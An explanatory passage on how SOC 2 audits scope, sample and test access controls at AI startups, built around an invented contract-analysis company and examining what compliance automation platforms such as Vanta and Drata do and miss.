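The wide boundary wouldn't automatically reduce that number. If Tarnbrook's rules authorize all 27 people, a clean report would mainly mean that the actual permissions matched the rules. But the controls and tests would cover the bucket, and the auditor would have reason to ask why a labeling tool can read every version of the model. Under either boundary, the auditor wouldn't test the rental company's administrators unless Tarnbrook persuaded the company to take part under the inclusive method.

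### Whether the narrow boundary is fair

Sensiba, an audit firm, says companies may include only some of their services but can't "cherry-pick" within a service they include. Whether Tarnbrook breaks that rule depends on how its systems connect. If the production servers loaded the weights directly from the bucket each time they started, the bucket would plainly be part of the service, and management couldn't exclude it. Because Tarnbrook instead copies the weights to production at each release, it can argue that the bucket belongs to research.

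A strict auditor might still object, because someone who tampers with the file in the bucket could change how the model treats customers' contracts after the next release. Tarnbrook would need to check the file for tampering before release to answer that objection. This check would protect customers from a corrupted model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights.

The contractors are easier to leave out because they work only on public contracts. If they labeled customers' documents, the narrow boundary would exclude 15 people who read data Tarnbrook had promised to protect. An auditor who knew this should treat the omission as material.

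Companies have several good reasons to keep the boundary narrow. A bank that uses the API has little interest in an experimental product it never bought. Researchers may rebuild a training system every week, and applying production rules to it could slow them down without making any customer's data safer. A wider scope also requires more evidence and testing, and Secure Controls Framework's *How is SOC 2 audit scope determined?* warns that adding components in the middle of an audit causes delays and extra cost. A narrow scope can even improve security. Tarnbrook can honestly leave its cluster out of the audit only if it keeps customers' contracts off the cluster, which means fewer people can read the contracts.

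A company with something to hide can use the same freedom. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, Zeltser argues from experience as a security executive that software vendors have an incentive to draw boundaries that exclude their weakest processes. He doesn't estimate how many do so, and a narrow boundary isn't evidence of bad faith. Still, the ban on cherry-picking won't remove that incentive at an AI startup, because research systems often have the loosest access and are the easiest for management to describe as separate from the service.

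### Why the weights tend to fall outside

Even a startup with nothing to hide has little reason to include its model weights in the report, since its commitments are mostly about customers' data. If someone stole Tarnbrook's weights, Tarnbrook could lose its main advantage over competitors without any harm to its customers. Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, announced its first SOC 2 report as assurance that it handles customers' data securely.

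AI developers give METR access to models they haven't released, and METR classes the performance, identity and even the existence of such a model as sensitive "collaborator data". It describes protecting this kind of data with code names, short retention periods and separation between teams. METR treats these facts as part of the system because it must protect them for the developer. For the developer, they are a trade secret that might never appear in its own SOC 2 report.

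The weights would also matter to a customer who paid Tarnbrook to fine-tune a model on its private documents, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. But Sensiba notes that SOC 2 reports are written for a broad audience, so they usually leave out highly customized services. A bank with a custom model might therefore need its own contract terms and evidence that Tarnbrook follows them.

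### What AI companies' published scopes look like

AI companies mostly define their scope by product. OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) covers one product, the Verbum Suite, for three months and for security only. ContractPodAi (2025), which sells contract software, commissioned a report covering a full year of its "AI based contract management solutions services system". In the *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) of CoGrader, an AI grading startup, the audited system is named only "Services System", so readers have to go to the description to learn what it includes.

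Large developers follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the enterprise products in scope, including the API Platform, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding assistant Codex. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest report covers the year ending June 30, 2026, and every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports on a page about its commercial products and directs consumer users to a separate page. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude for Enterprise as running in a production environment that an auditor has assessed under SOC 2.

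These public pages fit the general account, but they don't establish which copies of a model's weights the report covers. OpenAI says that an auditor evaluated the infrastructure supporting its business products. Servers that run a model need a copy of its weights, so the report probably covers at least some copies. OpenAI's product list doesn't include training clusters or stored weights, though the restricted report may still cover them.

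A company can also choose a wider boundary. *SOC Reports* (2026), from the accounting firm AAFCPAs, describes an AI platform developer's examination, which "centered on the AI itself as a core asset" and included controls around the company's data pipelines. Automation Consultants, which isn't an AI company, named its audited system the "Entire Company system". The AICPA also offers a separate examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which generally covers a whole organization's security program, though management can narrow it to a single system or business unit. Management can't carve out vendors, because it has to answer for every control in the program, whoever performs it. The report is suitable for the public, and an AI company could use it to show how it protects its model weights.

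## Granting, removing and reviewing access, and how an auditor tests it

An auditor preparing a Type II report has to judge events that may be months old, so a company needs to record each access decision at the time. A small company can do this with a spreadsheet, a ticketing tool and the logs its systems already keep.

Suppose that Tarnbrook, the invented startup that analyzes contracts for banks, chose the wide boundary, which includes the storage bucket with its model weights. Its report covers January to June. In those six months 14 people join and 5 leave, which brings the company to 40 staff. Tarnbrook also makes 180 access grants, each of which gives one person one role on one system. Its main access controls are:

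- The owner of a system approves each grant before an administrator makes it.
- New staff get only the access listed for their role.
- Leavers lose all access within one day.
- Every quarter, system owners review who has access and remove what people no longer need.

### Deciding who should have access

The work starts with a list of the systems in scope, and Tarnbrook has nine. Five are the production API, the customer document database, the storage bucket, the rented GPU cluster and the contractors' labeling tool. The other four are company tools that connect to them: single sign-on, the code repository, the release software and the support desk. Because of these four, the access controls cover the rest of the staff as well as the engineers and contractors. For each system, Tarnbrook records how people log in and names an owner who decides who gets access. This inventory is the record for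 this step, and all the later steps depend on it.

The usual failure is a tool outside single sign-on that nobody listed. *Common Criteria 6.3*, from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, describes companies that manage their users carefully in a central directory but ignore their network devices. A firewall, for instance, may still have its default username and password. At an AI startup, the unlisted tool could be a second GPU rental account that an engineer opened with a company card to meet a deadline. Nobody will close it when the engineer leaves, and no review will include it. Checking card statements is a crude but effective way to find such accounts.

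Next, the company decides what access each job needs. KirkpatrickPrice recommends starting from no access and adding only what a person needs for the work. The company records these decisions in a table of roles and systems. In Tarnbrook's table, a machine learning engineer can use the storage bucket and the cluster but can't open the document database, and a support worker can open only the support desk.

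Founders' access often doesn't follow this table. They became administrators of every system because they set up the first ones themselves, and few employees will tell a chief executive to give up that access. A founder's account is an attractive target because it opens every system and founders read a lot of email from strangers. Founders can use ordinary accounts for daily work and store the administrator login somewhere that takes two people to open.

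A company can also define roles so broadly that they reveal little about what people can access. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026), which the materials science software company has posted in full, describes three levels of access: administrator, user and none. An auditor can check the list of administrators, but a customer can't tell from these levels what an ordinary user can access.

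After that, someone asks for access and the owner agrees or refuses. The ticket should show who needs the access, which role on which system, who approved it and when. For a new hire, one ticket can cover everything that goes with the role. Startups tend to skip this step under pressure. For example, an engineer might ask for database access in a chat message, get it from a colleague within a minute, and have the ticket written a week later. Administrators can give themselves access without asking anyone. An auditor can catch a late ticket by comparing its approval time with the time the database's log shows access was granted, but only for the grants the auditor checks.

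### Issuing and removing credentials

Once the owner approves, an administrator creates the account or key. The record of this step is the system's own log entry, which should match the ticket. Shared accounts make this log much less useful. If five people log in to the labeling tool as "admin", the log shows that "admin" downloaded a file but not which of them did it. When one of the five leaves, someone has to change the password and give the new one to the other four. Many companies skip this because it is inconvenient. Keys that engineers use in scripts cause a similar problem, because unless Tarnbrook records who holds each key, it won't know which ones to delete later.

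When a person leaves, the company works through a checklist of every account and key the person held, noting the time of each removal. An auditor can compare these times with the person's last working day in payroll. One of Tarnbrook's five leavers is a machine learning engineer. The head of infrastructure disables the engineer's single sign-on account within an hour but misses a cloud key in the engineer's training scripts. The key, which can read the storage bucket, keeps working for 19 days.

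Small companies also tend to rely on one person for this work. QuesTek had promised to remove leavers' access within one business day, but its auditor found that two of the four leavers sampled had kept theirs for longer. Management explained that the IT employee who handled departures had also left, and that bringing in a replacement took time.

Manual controls seem to be a common weakness. KPMG (2024) studied more than 400 reports on controls from 2021 to 2023, most of them in financial services. Manual controls accounted for 89% of the exceptions in tests of operating effectiveness. Companies may simply have more manual controls than automated ones, so this figure doesn't show that manual controls fail more often. Still, it suggests that Tarnbrook would do well to have the payroll system trigger access removals.

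### Running the quarterly review

For a review, Tarnbrook exports the user list from single sign-on, adds each person's current permissions on every system, and compares the result with payroll and the table of roles. Each system's owner marks the lines for that system "keep" or "remove". An administrator removes the marked access and exports the list again to confirm the removals. The record consists of both exports, the owners' decisions and a ticket for each removal.

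Reviewers at startups often approve their own access. Tarnbrook's head of infrastructure owns the cloud account and holds its most powerful role, so they would normally review their own access to it. Tarnbrook can have the chief technology officer review that access instead. A careless reviewer is harder to guard against, because a list with every line marked "keep" looks the same whether or not anyone read it.

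In March, Tarnbrook's owners mark 11 access grants for removal, and an administrator removes ten. Nobody opens a ticket to remove the last one, which lets a product manager see the history of software releases. In June, a different reviewer who doesn't know about the March decision marks the same grant "keep".

### Getting a complete list

To test whether Tarnbrook removes leavers' access on time, the auditor first needs a list of everyone who left. Auditors call a full set of events like this a population, and they must check that it is complete before picking items from it. This is easy for a control that runs on a schedule, since a quarterly review should happen twice in six months, but harder for one that runs only when something happens, such as an employee leaving.

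Moschella's *SOC 2 Challenges* compares two sources for the list of leavers, the ticketing tool and payroll. A list from the ticketing tool includes only people whose departure led to a ticket, so it leaves out anyone the company forgot to open one for. Payroll is a better source because it doesn't depend on the removal process. At Tarnbrook, payroll would still miss the 15 labeling contractors if they send invoices, so the auditor also needs a list of contracts that ended.

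The auditor should also check how the company produced the list. Moschella says auditors usually want a screenshot of the report's settings or a copy of the query, because a company could leave out the last two months of the year. Auditors at Linford & Co may sit with the system administrator and watch the export.

Access grants are harder to list than leavers. According to Moschella, most systems can report when someone created or disabled an account, but many, including Microsoft's widely used Active Directory, can't list changes in permissions. Some companies save an access report every week and compare the reports to find the changes. Using approved tickets as the list instead would make the test almost certain to pass, because the list would leave out any access granted without a ticket. Tarnbrook's auditor therefore takes the 180 grants from the systems' logs.

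### Four kinds of test

QuesTek's auditor used the four standard kinds of test, which PCAOB's *AS 2201* ranks by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. That standard covers audits of listed companies' financial controls, but the ranking makes sense for SOC 2 as well. From weakest to strongest, Tarnbrook's auditor could use them like this:

| Test | What the auditor does | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
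| Inquiry | Asks the head of infrastructure how leavers lose access | What the head of infrastructure says happens |
| Observation | Watches an administrator disable an account | That the process works while an auditor is watching |
| Inspection | Compares each leaver's last day with the systems' logs | That someone removed the access, and when, if the logs are genuine and complete |
| Reperformance | Repeats the March review using the original exports | Whether a careful reviewer would have made the same decisions |

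Inquiry alone isn't enough to conclude that a control works, under both the PCAOB standard and the AICPA guidance that Linford & Co quotes. The Journal of Accountancy warns that auditors who rush may rely too heavily on inquiry and accept the client's answers without checking them. Linford & Co also describes a fifth kind of test, in which the auditor uses software to check every item instead of a sample. Automation platforms can supply data for such checks, although KPMG cautions that the platforms may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it is effective.

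A customer can see in the report's tests column which kinds of test the auditor used. In QuesTek's report, most of the access tests begin with "Inspected". What the auditor inspected also matters. For the annual access review, the auditor inspected documentation to determine that QuesTek had performed a review, but the test as described didn't check whether anyone carried out the reviewer's decisions. Tarnbrook would pass the same test, because it held both of its reviews. For joiners, the auditor tested whether they got appropriate access within a week of starting, which partly measures how quickly QuesTek sets people up.

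The AICPA's updated guide asks for more than this. According to KSM's *What's New with SOC 2*, it lists what auditors need to understand about the design of review controls and suggests how much to test them. Tarnbrook's auditor checks all 11 "remove" decisions against the systems and finds the one that nobody carried out.

### What a clean sample leaves possible

Auditors rarely check every item in a large population. Linford & Co starts with 25 items when it expects no failures in a population of 250 or more, and uses a separate table for smaller populations. Tarnbrook's auditor also picks 25 at random from the 180 grants. All 25 were approved before access was given.

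How many of the other grants could lack one? Let *p* be the share of all grants without a prior approval. The chance that a randomly chosen grant passes is 1 − *p*, so in a large population the chance that 25 in a row pass is (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest failure rate that the sample can't rule out with 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

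If about 11% of the grants had no prior approval, an auditor would still draw a sample with no exceptions one time in twenty. The 11% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate. The true rate could well be zero, but the auditor can't confirm that from the sample.

McGraw Hill's *Exhibit EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces the AICPA's figures for other results, along with a companion table for 90% confidence:

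| Items tested | Failures found | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| 40 | 1 | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| 60 | 2 | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.5% | 10.8% |

If Linford &amp; Co finds one failure among 25 items, it expands the sample to 40. After a second failure it expands the sample to 60, and after a third it concludes that the control isn't working. The firm aims for at least 90% confidence. In the last column, every passing result is below 10%, and every result that leads to more testing or fails the control is above 10%. In effect, the firm accepts a control if it can be fairly confident that the failure rate is under 10%. The real limits are slightly higher after an expansion, because the AICPA's figures assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance.

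The figures also assume a large population, and Tarnbrook's 180 grants are few enough to change them slightly. If 18 of the 180 lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would still include none of them about 6% of the time. With 19, the chance would be just under 5%, so the limit is about 10% instead of 11%.

The formula works only for random selection. Linford & Co also allows haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a random number tool, and block selection, such as the five most recent events. If Tarnbrook's auditor took the last 25 grants, they might all be from June, when staff knew the audit was coming.

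Even random sampling is much better at measuring how consistently a company follows its process than at finding a single bad grant. If one engineer had given themselves access to the storage bucket in February, the auditor would have a 25 in 180 chance, or about 14%, of picking that grant. PCAOB's *AS 2315* uses the term "sampling risk" for the possibility that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a full check, and this risk grows as the sample shrinks. A few missed items don't matter much in most business processes, but one unapproved grant is enough for someone to copy the weights.

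When a population is small, the auditor can avoid the problem by testing everything. Tarnbrook had only five leavers, and a sample of two would have a 40% chance of including the one with the forgotten key. Even an auditor who tested all five would have to check keys as well as single sign-on accounts to find it.

Reports don't always give the sample size. QuesTek's auditor describes "a sample of new employees" without saying how many. The report gives the number of leavers tested, four, only because the control failed for two of them. A customer who wants to know how far to rely on "no exceptions noted" would have to ask how many items the auditor tested, and out of how many.

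### Two exceptions and a clean opinion

Tarnbrook's auditor ends up with these results:

| Control | Population | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before access | 180 grants, from system logs | 25 | No exceptions |
| Access limited to the role | 14 joiners, from payroll | 5 | No exceptions |
| Removal within one day | 5 leavers, from payroll | 5 | One exception: a cloud key worked for 19 days |
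| Quarterly review and removal | 2 reviews | 2 | One exception: nobody carried out one of 11 removals |

The auditor has to record both exceptions, and one late removal among five leavers is a high failure rate. Under Linford & Co's approach, any failure in a small population means the control didn't operate effectively. But the opinion covers whether the controls as a whole met the criteria, so the auditor still has to decide how much the failure matters. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination* lists factors auditors weigh, including how likely the failures are to cause errors, how large those errors could be, what failure rate the auditor had decided to tolerate, and how widespread the problem is.

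In the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a deficiency depends on what it could have allowed, whether or not anything went wrong. Tarnbrook could point out that nobody used the key after the engineer left, but a better argument is that another control limited the damage, which auditors call a compensating control. Tarnbrook runs a monthly scan for keys that belong to former staff, and the scan found this one on day 19. The PCAOB expects a compensating control to be precise enough to catch a failure that matters, and auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a monthly scan is precise enough for a key that should have stopped working within a day.

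The auditor would also consider that the key could be used to read the model weights but not the document database. Tarnbrook's commitments to its customers concern the customers' contracts, so an auditor could treat the failure as minor because it exposed only Tarnbrook's own property. A customer who cared about the weights would find the 19 days more worrying. The other exception let a product manager see release history, which posed little risk. A clean opinion with two exceptions would be a normal result.

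QuesTek's report shows how much failure this judgment can allow. The auditor, Insight Assurance, gave a clean opinion for the year to February 2026 even though half of the sampled leavers had kept their access too long. QuesTek had also missed its own deadline for fixing 917 of 932 high-severity software vulnerabilities. Management blamed an outside IT provider that had failed to send reports and then closed down. The auditor didn't explain in its opinion why these failures left the conclusion unchanged. It may have had good reasons, since it saw evidence that readers can't, but a reader could fairly ask what they were.

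The number of exceptions is a poor way to compare reports, because one problem can be counted more than once. QuesTek's late access removals appear four times because two overlapping controls cover departures and each is listed under both CC6.2 and CC6.3. Exceptions are also common. Lazarus Alliance's *7 Most Common SOC 2* covers 75 examinations, of which 71% had at least one exception, and the median among those was two. First-time examinations had exceptions more often than renewals. These figures come from one firm, so other auditors' clients may differ.

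### Controls that nothing triggered

Some controls operate only after a particular event, so the auditor can't test them if the event never happens. QuesTek hired no contractors during the year, so its auditor couldn't test whether new contractors accept the security policies. In such cases the auditor writes "No testing performed" and adds a footnote that the circumstances for the control didn't occur. The missing test isn't an exception and doesn't count against the opinion, but it leaves no evidence that the control works.

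The auditor should still check that the event didn't happen. QuesTek's auditor asked management about contractors and also inspected the personnel list. This works well for hiring, because companies keep payroll and personnel records for other reasons, but less well for security incidents. Strike Graph's *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page from an automation platform, suggests that a company with no incidents upload a text file saying so and refer in it to the incident list and the response policy, but a company that is bad at detecting intrusions could write the same file in good faith.

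None of Tarnbrook's 15 labeling contractors ended their contracts between January and June, so the auditor can't test whether departing contractors' keys are revoked. But if one of them stopped working in March without formally ending the contract, Tarnbrook's records would still show the contractor as active, and the key would keep working. The auditor would then add a footnote that the control couldn't be tested, when the report should list an exception.

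Reports on smaller companies and shorter observation periods are likely to contain more of these footnotes. If Tarnbrook had chosen a three-month period in which nobody left, the auditor would have had no departures to test, and the forgotten key would have gone unnoticed in the next period unless the new auditor looked for it.

### An account missing from every list

Tarnbrook's release software copies new weights to production using a service account that an engineer created directly in the cloud account two years ago. The service account can read every version of the model. Its key is stored in the release software, and eight product engineers can edit the scripts that run there. None of them has permission to open the bucket that holds the weights, but any of them could copy the weights somewhere else by adding a line to a script.

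None of the auditor's tests covers this service account. It was created before the observation period, so it isn't among the 180 grants. Payroll records of people joining and leaving don't include it because it isn't an employee. The quarterly review would be the most likely to find it, but Tarnbrook builds the review from the single sign-on user list, which doesn't include the account. The monthly scan looks only for keys that belong to former staff.

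Testing more items wouldn't help, since an auditor could check every line of the user list and still miss an account that isn't on it. There is also no exception to record, because Tarnbrook did review every user on its list. The problem is the control's design. Unified Compliance's *Determine if the audit assertion's in scope controls are reasonable*, a digest that includes passages from the AICPA's guide, distinguishes a deficiency in design, where the controls don't sufficiently address a risk, from a deficiency in operation, where a well-designed control didn't work as intended. An auditor who knew about the service account could report a deficiency in design, especially since the AICPA's 2022 points of focus mention service accounts.

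To find such an account, the auditor has to start from the model weights instead of a list of staff. Tarnbrook can query its cloud provider's permission system for every identity, human or software, that can read the storage bucket holding the weights. The results would include the release software's account, and the auditor could then ask who can use it.

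## How automation platforms get a startup to a report quickly

Tarnbrook could gather all of this evidence by hand, but many startups buy an automation platform that gathers much of it and supplies ready-made controls and policies. The Journal of Accountancy puts the number of vendors in the dozens. Vanta, one of the best known, had about 16,000 customers in April 2026, according to an estimate by Sacra, which researches private companies. Drata and Secureframe sell similar products. All of them prepare a company for the audit, but a CPA firm still has to sign the opinion.

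### From connected systems to a passing test

The startup first connects the platform to its cloud provider, code repository, personnel system and identity provider (the service behind single sign-on). These connections are mostly read-only. On AWS, Drata reads settings and activity logs through a temporary role based on SecurityAudit, a set of permissions that Amazon maintains. Vanta can confirm that a storage bucket is encrypted without opening its files, as DeLange explains in *What Access does Vanta have into Integrations?*, a Vanta help article. Vanta's AWS role also includes a rule that denies Vanta access to sensitive data, according to Cloud Posse's documentation. A platform connected to Tarnbrook's cloud account should therefore be able to see the settings on the bucket that holds the model weights, but not copy the weights.

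The platform then runs tests on the data it has collected. According to Vanta's developer documentation, each test applies a rule, such as "multifactor authentication is on", to every record of one kind, such as user accounts. As soon as a company connects a system, Vanta creates the built-in tests that apply to it, already mapped to controls and criteria. For example, the multifactor test might support a control on logins, which supports criterion CC6.1. Vanta said in 2024 that its tests run hourly, so if someone turns off a security setting at noon, the test for it should fail that afternoon.

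Vanta describes its built-in rules as "usually the audit floor". A company can write its own stricter tests. It can also change some built-in limits, such as how often engineers must replace their access keys, according to DeLange in *Customizing Automated Tests*.

Some tests pass without any evidence of what the company does. Vanta passes a test automatically when a connected service has a security setting permanently switched on. If the service has no API for checking the setting, Vanta relies on the service's own security documentation. Drata's *Test: Termination Process and Checklist* describes a test that fails if the company's policies don't contain a checklist for departures. Uploading a policy with a checklist fixes the failure, even if nobody has used the checklist.

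The policies and controls often come from templates. Sacra's *Prescriptive SOC 2 Defaults for Startups* quotes Vanta's chief executive, Christina Cacioppo, who says that Vanta lists the best practices and customers can "change stuff on the edges". Drata's access control template includes deadlines for removing leavers' access, and Drata's standard control sets the limit at one business day. A startup that accepts the template commits to that deadline, whether or not its founders thought about it. QuesTek made the same commitment and missed the deadline for half of the leavers its auditor sampled.

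### Access reviews and AI agents

Platforms can also replace the spreadsheet in a quarterly access review. According to Vanta's *Access Reviews*, Vanta fills in the accounts from connected systems, and the startup uploads a spreadsheet or screenshots for the rest. A reviewer marks each account "approve", "deny" or "change roles". Vanta doesn't change any access itself, but nobody can complete the review until someone has added evidence for every change.

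This would have helped Tarnbrook, where nobody carried out one of the 11 removals in March, because the missing evidence would have kept the review open. A careless administrator could still have closed it, since Vanta accepts a typed note as evidence. But Vanta also flags people who still have an account after a reviewer denied them access, so Tarnbrook might have found the mistake before June. Vanta updates these flags daily, and also flags accounts with no recent login and accounts whose owners' job titles don't match the company's access policy. It may charge extra for both the reviews and the flags.

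The software does less to guard against careless or self-interested reviewers. Tarnbrook's head of infrastructure could approve their own administrator role by entering a reason for the self-review, and approving anyone else's access requires no explanation.

Vendors have since added AI agents. Vanta introduced one in mid-2025 to take over manual work on policies, audits and questionnaires. According to Vanta's announcement, the agent also compares uploaded evidence with the required criteria so that customers can fix gaps before the audit. In the same announcement, Vanta introduced a server based on MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. In 2026, Vanta described a Compliance Agent that collects and reviews evidence and finds inconsistencies between policies, while people make the final decisions.

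An agent that detects a missing screenshot saves a round of emails, but it would probably have accepted Tarnbrook's access reviews. Their paperwork could look complete even though the user list omitted the service account that can read every version of the model weights.

### Testing whether a departed employee still has an account

Drata's *Test 95* checks whether former employees still have access to a company's cloud provider. Drata compares the personnel list, which shows who has left, with the list of accounts at the cloud provider. Someone at the startup links any account that Drata hasn't automatically matched to a person. If a person who has left is linked to an account that still works, the test fails and Drata names the person. The company then removes the access or, if the person hasn't left, corrects the personnel list. *Test 94* makes a similar comparison for the code repository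 and also looks for the date access ended.

A pass means that at the last update, nobody on the list of former staff was linked to a working account at the connected cloud provider. This is useful because companies often forget to close accounts when people leave, and a program that checks every leaver throughout the year will find more of these accounts than an auditor who samples two leavers.

When one of Tarnbrook's machine learning engineers left, a cloud key with read access to the model weights kept working for 19 days. Whether this test would have caught it depends on whose key it was. If the key belonged to the engineer's own cloud account, the test would have failed until someone removed the account, and Tarnbrook would probably have known within a day. If the engineer had copied a key from the shared "training-jobs" account, the test would have passed on all 19 days because nobody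 would have linked that account to the engineer.

The vendors tell customers to exclude service accounts like "training-jobs" from checks on people. Drata has customers mark these accounts as out of scope and record a reason that the auditor can read. According to DeLange's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Vanta stops several checks on a profile once a customer marks it as a service account. Secureframe's *Unlinked accounts* suggests entering a fictitious name and email address to make such accounts easy to identify. Excluding service accounts is sensible for a test about departures, since they aren't employees, but people who know an account's keys may keep a copy when they leave.

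Systems that the startup hasn't connected need a manual check. Hodo's *Offboarding Personnel* describes how an administrator ticks off each one in Vanta after confirming that the access is gone, or ticks them all at once with the "Mark all deactivated" button. Google Drive is on the manual list even for companies that have connected Google Workspace. The list contains only connected systems and vendors the company has rated as high risk, according to Vanta's *How to manually deactivate unmonitored accounts in the Offboarding Task Sets?*. A second GPU rental account that an engineer opened with a company card wouldn't appear on it. Privacy requirements often rule out connecting a system, according to a customer's otherwise positive May 2026 review on AWS Marketplace's *Vanta* page.

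An error in the personnel list can also produce a false pass. DeLange notes in *Off-boarding from HRIS not Reflecting in Vanta* that if a company closes a leaver's single sign-on account but forgets to update the personnel system, Vanta may still list the person as employed. A startup's labeling contractors may not be in the personnel system at all.

The departure test also doesn't cover what an account can do. AWS stores permissions in policy documents that list actions and the resources they apply to, and an account may get its permissions indirectly, through a group or a role. A program that looks for everyone who can read the weights has to check all of these layers. Vanta's custom tests can't read nested data, so the company would have to extract the answer itself and send it to Vanta as a simple field. Secureframe sometimes can't show an account's role because the connected system's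 API doesn't provide it, according to Price's *How to Review and Manage Account User Access in Secureframe*.

The test also doesn't check whether people needed the access they were given. If all 25 engineers at a startup have administrator rights and none of them has left, the startup passes.

Finally, companies can clear a failure without removing anything. For HubSpot, a sales tool, Vanta lists three methods: deleting the account, marking it as belonging to an outsider or to no person, or no longer monitoring it in that test. Vanta recommends that companies ask their auditor if they are unsure which to use. All three methods have legitimate uses, but a founder with an audit next week may choose the quickest.

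### What the auditor and customers see

The auditor works in a separate view of the platform, and the customer decides part of what Vanta shows there. Vanta's *Auditor Visibility into Test Data* and Vanta's *Deactivated Tests* give the following rules:

| What happened during the observation period | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| The company fixed a failure after its deadline, or missed the deadline altogether | The failure |
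| The company fixed a failure before its deadline | Nothing |
| A failure's deadline falls after the period ends | Nothing |
| The company excluded an account or other item from a test | Its name and the reason |
| The company switched off a whole test | No reason, unless the company adds a comment in the audit portal |
| Vanta received raw data from a connected system | Nothing |

Leaving out failures that the company fixed in time is fair, since the company kept its promise. But a company that sets longer deadlines shows its auditor fewer failures. If Tarnbrook had given itself 30 days, a key that worked for 19 days wouldn't appear in the auditor's view.

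The lack of raw data is a bigger problem, because the auditor can't tell from the portal alone whether the platform collected every account. Moss Adams warned in 2021 that these tools can force auditors to rely on a platform's connections even if no one has validated the data they supply. It added that auditors still have to understand how each company set up the tool and check that its data is complete. Tarnbrook's auditor could check completeness by watching an administrator export the user list directly from the cloud provider and comparing it with the platform's list. The auditor should also ask about disconnected systems, because tests can become "Not Applicable" or disappear when a system is disconnected, according to Vanta's *Why does my Test count change?*.

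Customers see less than the auditor does. Vendors sell trust pages as an additional product, and Vanta's list price is $6,000 a year for companies with up to 20 employees. Drata (2025) announced that more than 50 of its customers had put their trust pages in their AWS Marketplace listings, where buyers can view them while choosing a product.

### A timeline and budget for the first two reports

Suppose Tarnbrook is starting from nothing and wants a Type I report to show to a bank, followed by a Type II report over three months. Three months is typically the minimum period, and six is more common for a first report, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Costs*, a guide from a security vendor. A fast but realistic schedule might look like this:

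| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Choose the scope, hire an auditor and connect the systems |
| 3–8 | Adapt the policies, fix failing tests and hold a first access review |
| 9–12 | The auditor examines the design of the controls and issues the Type I report |
| 9–21 | Observation period for the Type II report |
| 22–26 | The auditor tests how the controls worked and issues the Type II report |

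The total is six months, the low end of the 6 to 12 months that Drata's *How Much Does a SOC 2 Audit Cost?* and the law firm Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* both give for a Type II report. *SOC 2 Costs*, by Agency, which resells Vanta and Drata, gives a longer 9 to 18 months for a Type II report and 8 to 22 weeks for a Type I.

Tarnbrook's first-year budget, at Drata's list price on AWS Marketplace and with Drata's 2026 estimates for everything else, would be:

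| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Platform subscription for up to 50 staff | $15,000 |
| Type I audit | $7,500–$15,000 |
| Type II audit | $12,000–$20,000 |
| Penetration test | $5,000–$15,000 |
| Total | $39,500–$65,000 |

In a penetration test, the company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. SOC 2 doesn't always require one, but many customers do. If Tarnbrook skipped the Type I report, the total would be $32,000 to $50,000. Drata's example for a 25-employee startup, which includes a Type II audit but not a Type I, comes to about $28,000.

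Prices vary widely between sellers. Agency's *Vanta Pricing*, updated in August 2026, lists prices starting at $18,432 a year for a company of Tarnbrook's size. Secureframe's platform costs $7,500 for up to 100 employees, with SOC 2 or any other standard priced separately, according to AWS Marketplace's *Secureframe Automated Security, Privacy & Compliance Platform*. Agency sells startups with up to 20 employees a full first-year package for $9,700, of which $2,500 covers the audit, a penetration test and managed services. Drata's lowest estimate for a Type II audit alone is $12,000, and Probo (2025) calls a $2,000 audit "a red flag, not a bargain". The $2,500 in Agency's package seems to leave little for an auditor's time once the penetration test is paid for.

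The budget also leaves out staff time. Probo estimates that a founder or engineer will spend 40 to 100 hours on the work with a tool, or 5 to 10 hours if someone else does it. Probo is also a vendor, so these are marketing figures, but even 100 hours is only two and a half weeks of full-time work.

### Where the speed comes from

Software can't shorten the observation period, which takes up half of Tarnbrook's 26 weeks and during which the controls have to run. Choosing a three-month period instead of a six-month one saves 13 weeks, but Tarnbrook could make the same choice if it kept its records in a spreadsheet. The shorter period also gives the auditor fewer departures and new accounts to test. A vendor can't honestly promise a Type II report within weeks to a company that has just set up its controls. The promise is more plausible for a company that has records showing its controls have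 been running for months, because it can choose a period that has already ended.

Platforms save time on collecting evidence. Drata says its product replaces hundreds of hours of manual work and cuts total costs by 30 to 50%. Vanta says its AI agent saves customers an average of four hours a week, a figure repeated in Help Net Security's *Vanta’s Agentic Trust Platform redefines how enterprises earn, prove, and scale trust*. Even the accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy, who are critical of the vendors, accept that pulling data straight from a client's systems is more efficient than asking for dozens of screenshots. If the data is complete, collecting it this way makes the report no less useful to its readers.

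Ready-made controls save the weeks a startup would otherwise spend deciding which controls to commit to. Much of that time would be wasted, because few founders will write a better password policy than the template. But some of it would go to working out which assets the company has and which need the most protection, and a template can't be used to determine that.

An audit can also be quick because the auditor tested less. The Journal of Accountancy reports that some firms sign reports within days or weeks, and that vendors' promises pressure auditors to keep up. Some platforms also refer startups to particular audit firms, which adds to the pressure. A customer can't tell from the date on a report whether the evidence was well organized or the auditor skipped work. The tests column is a better guide, especially if most of the entries begin with "Inquired", which means the auditor asked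 someone about the control.

### The case for the platforms

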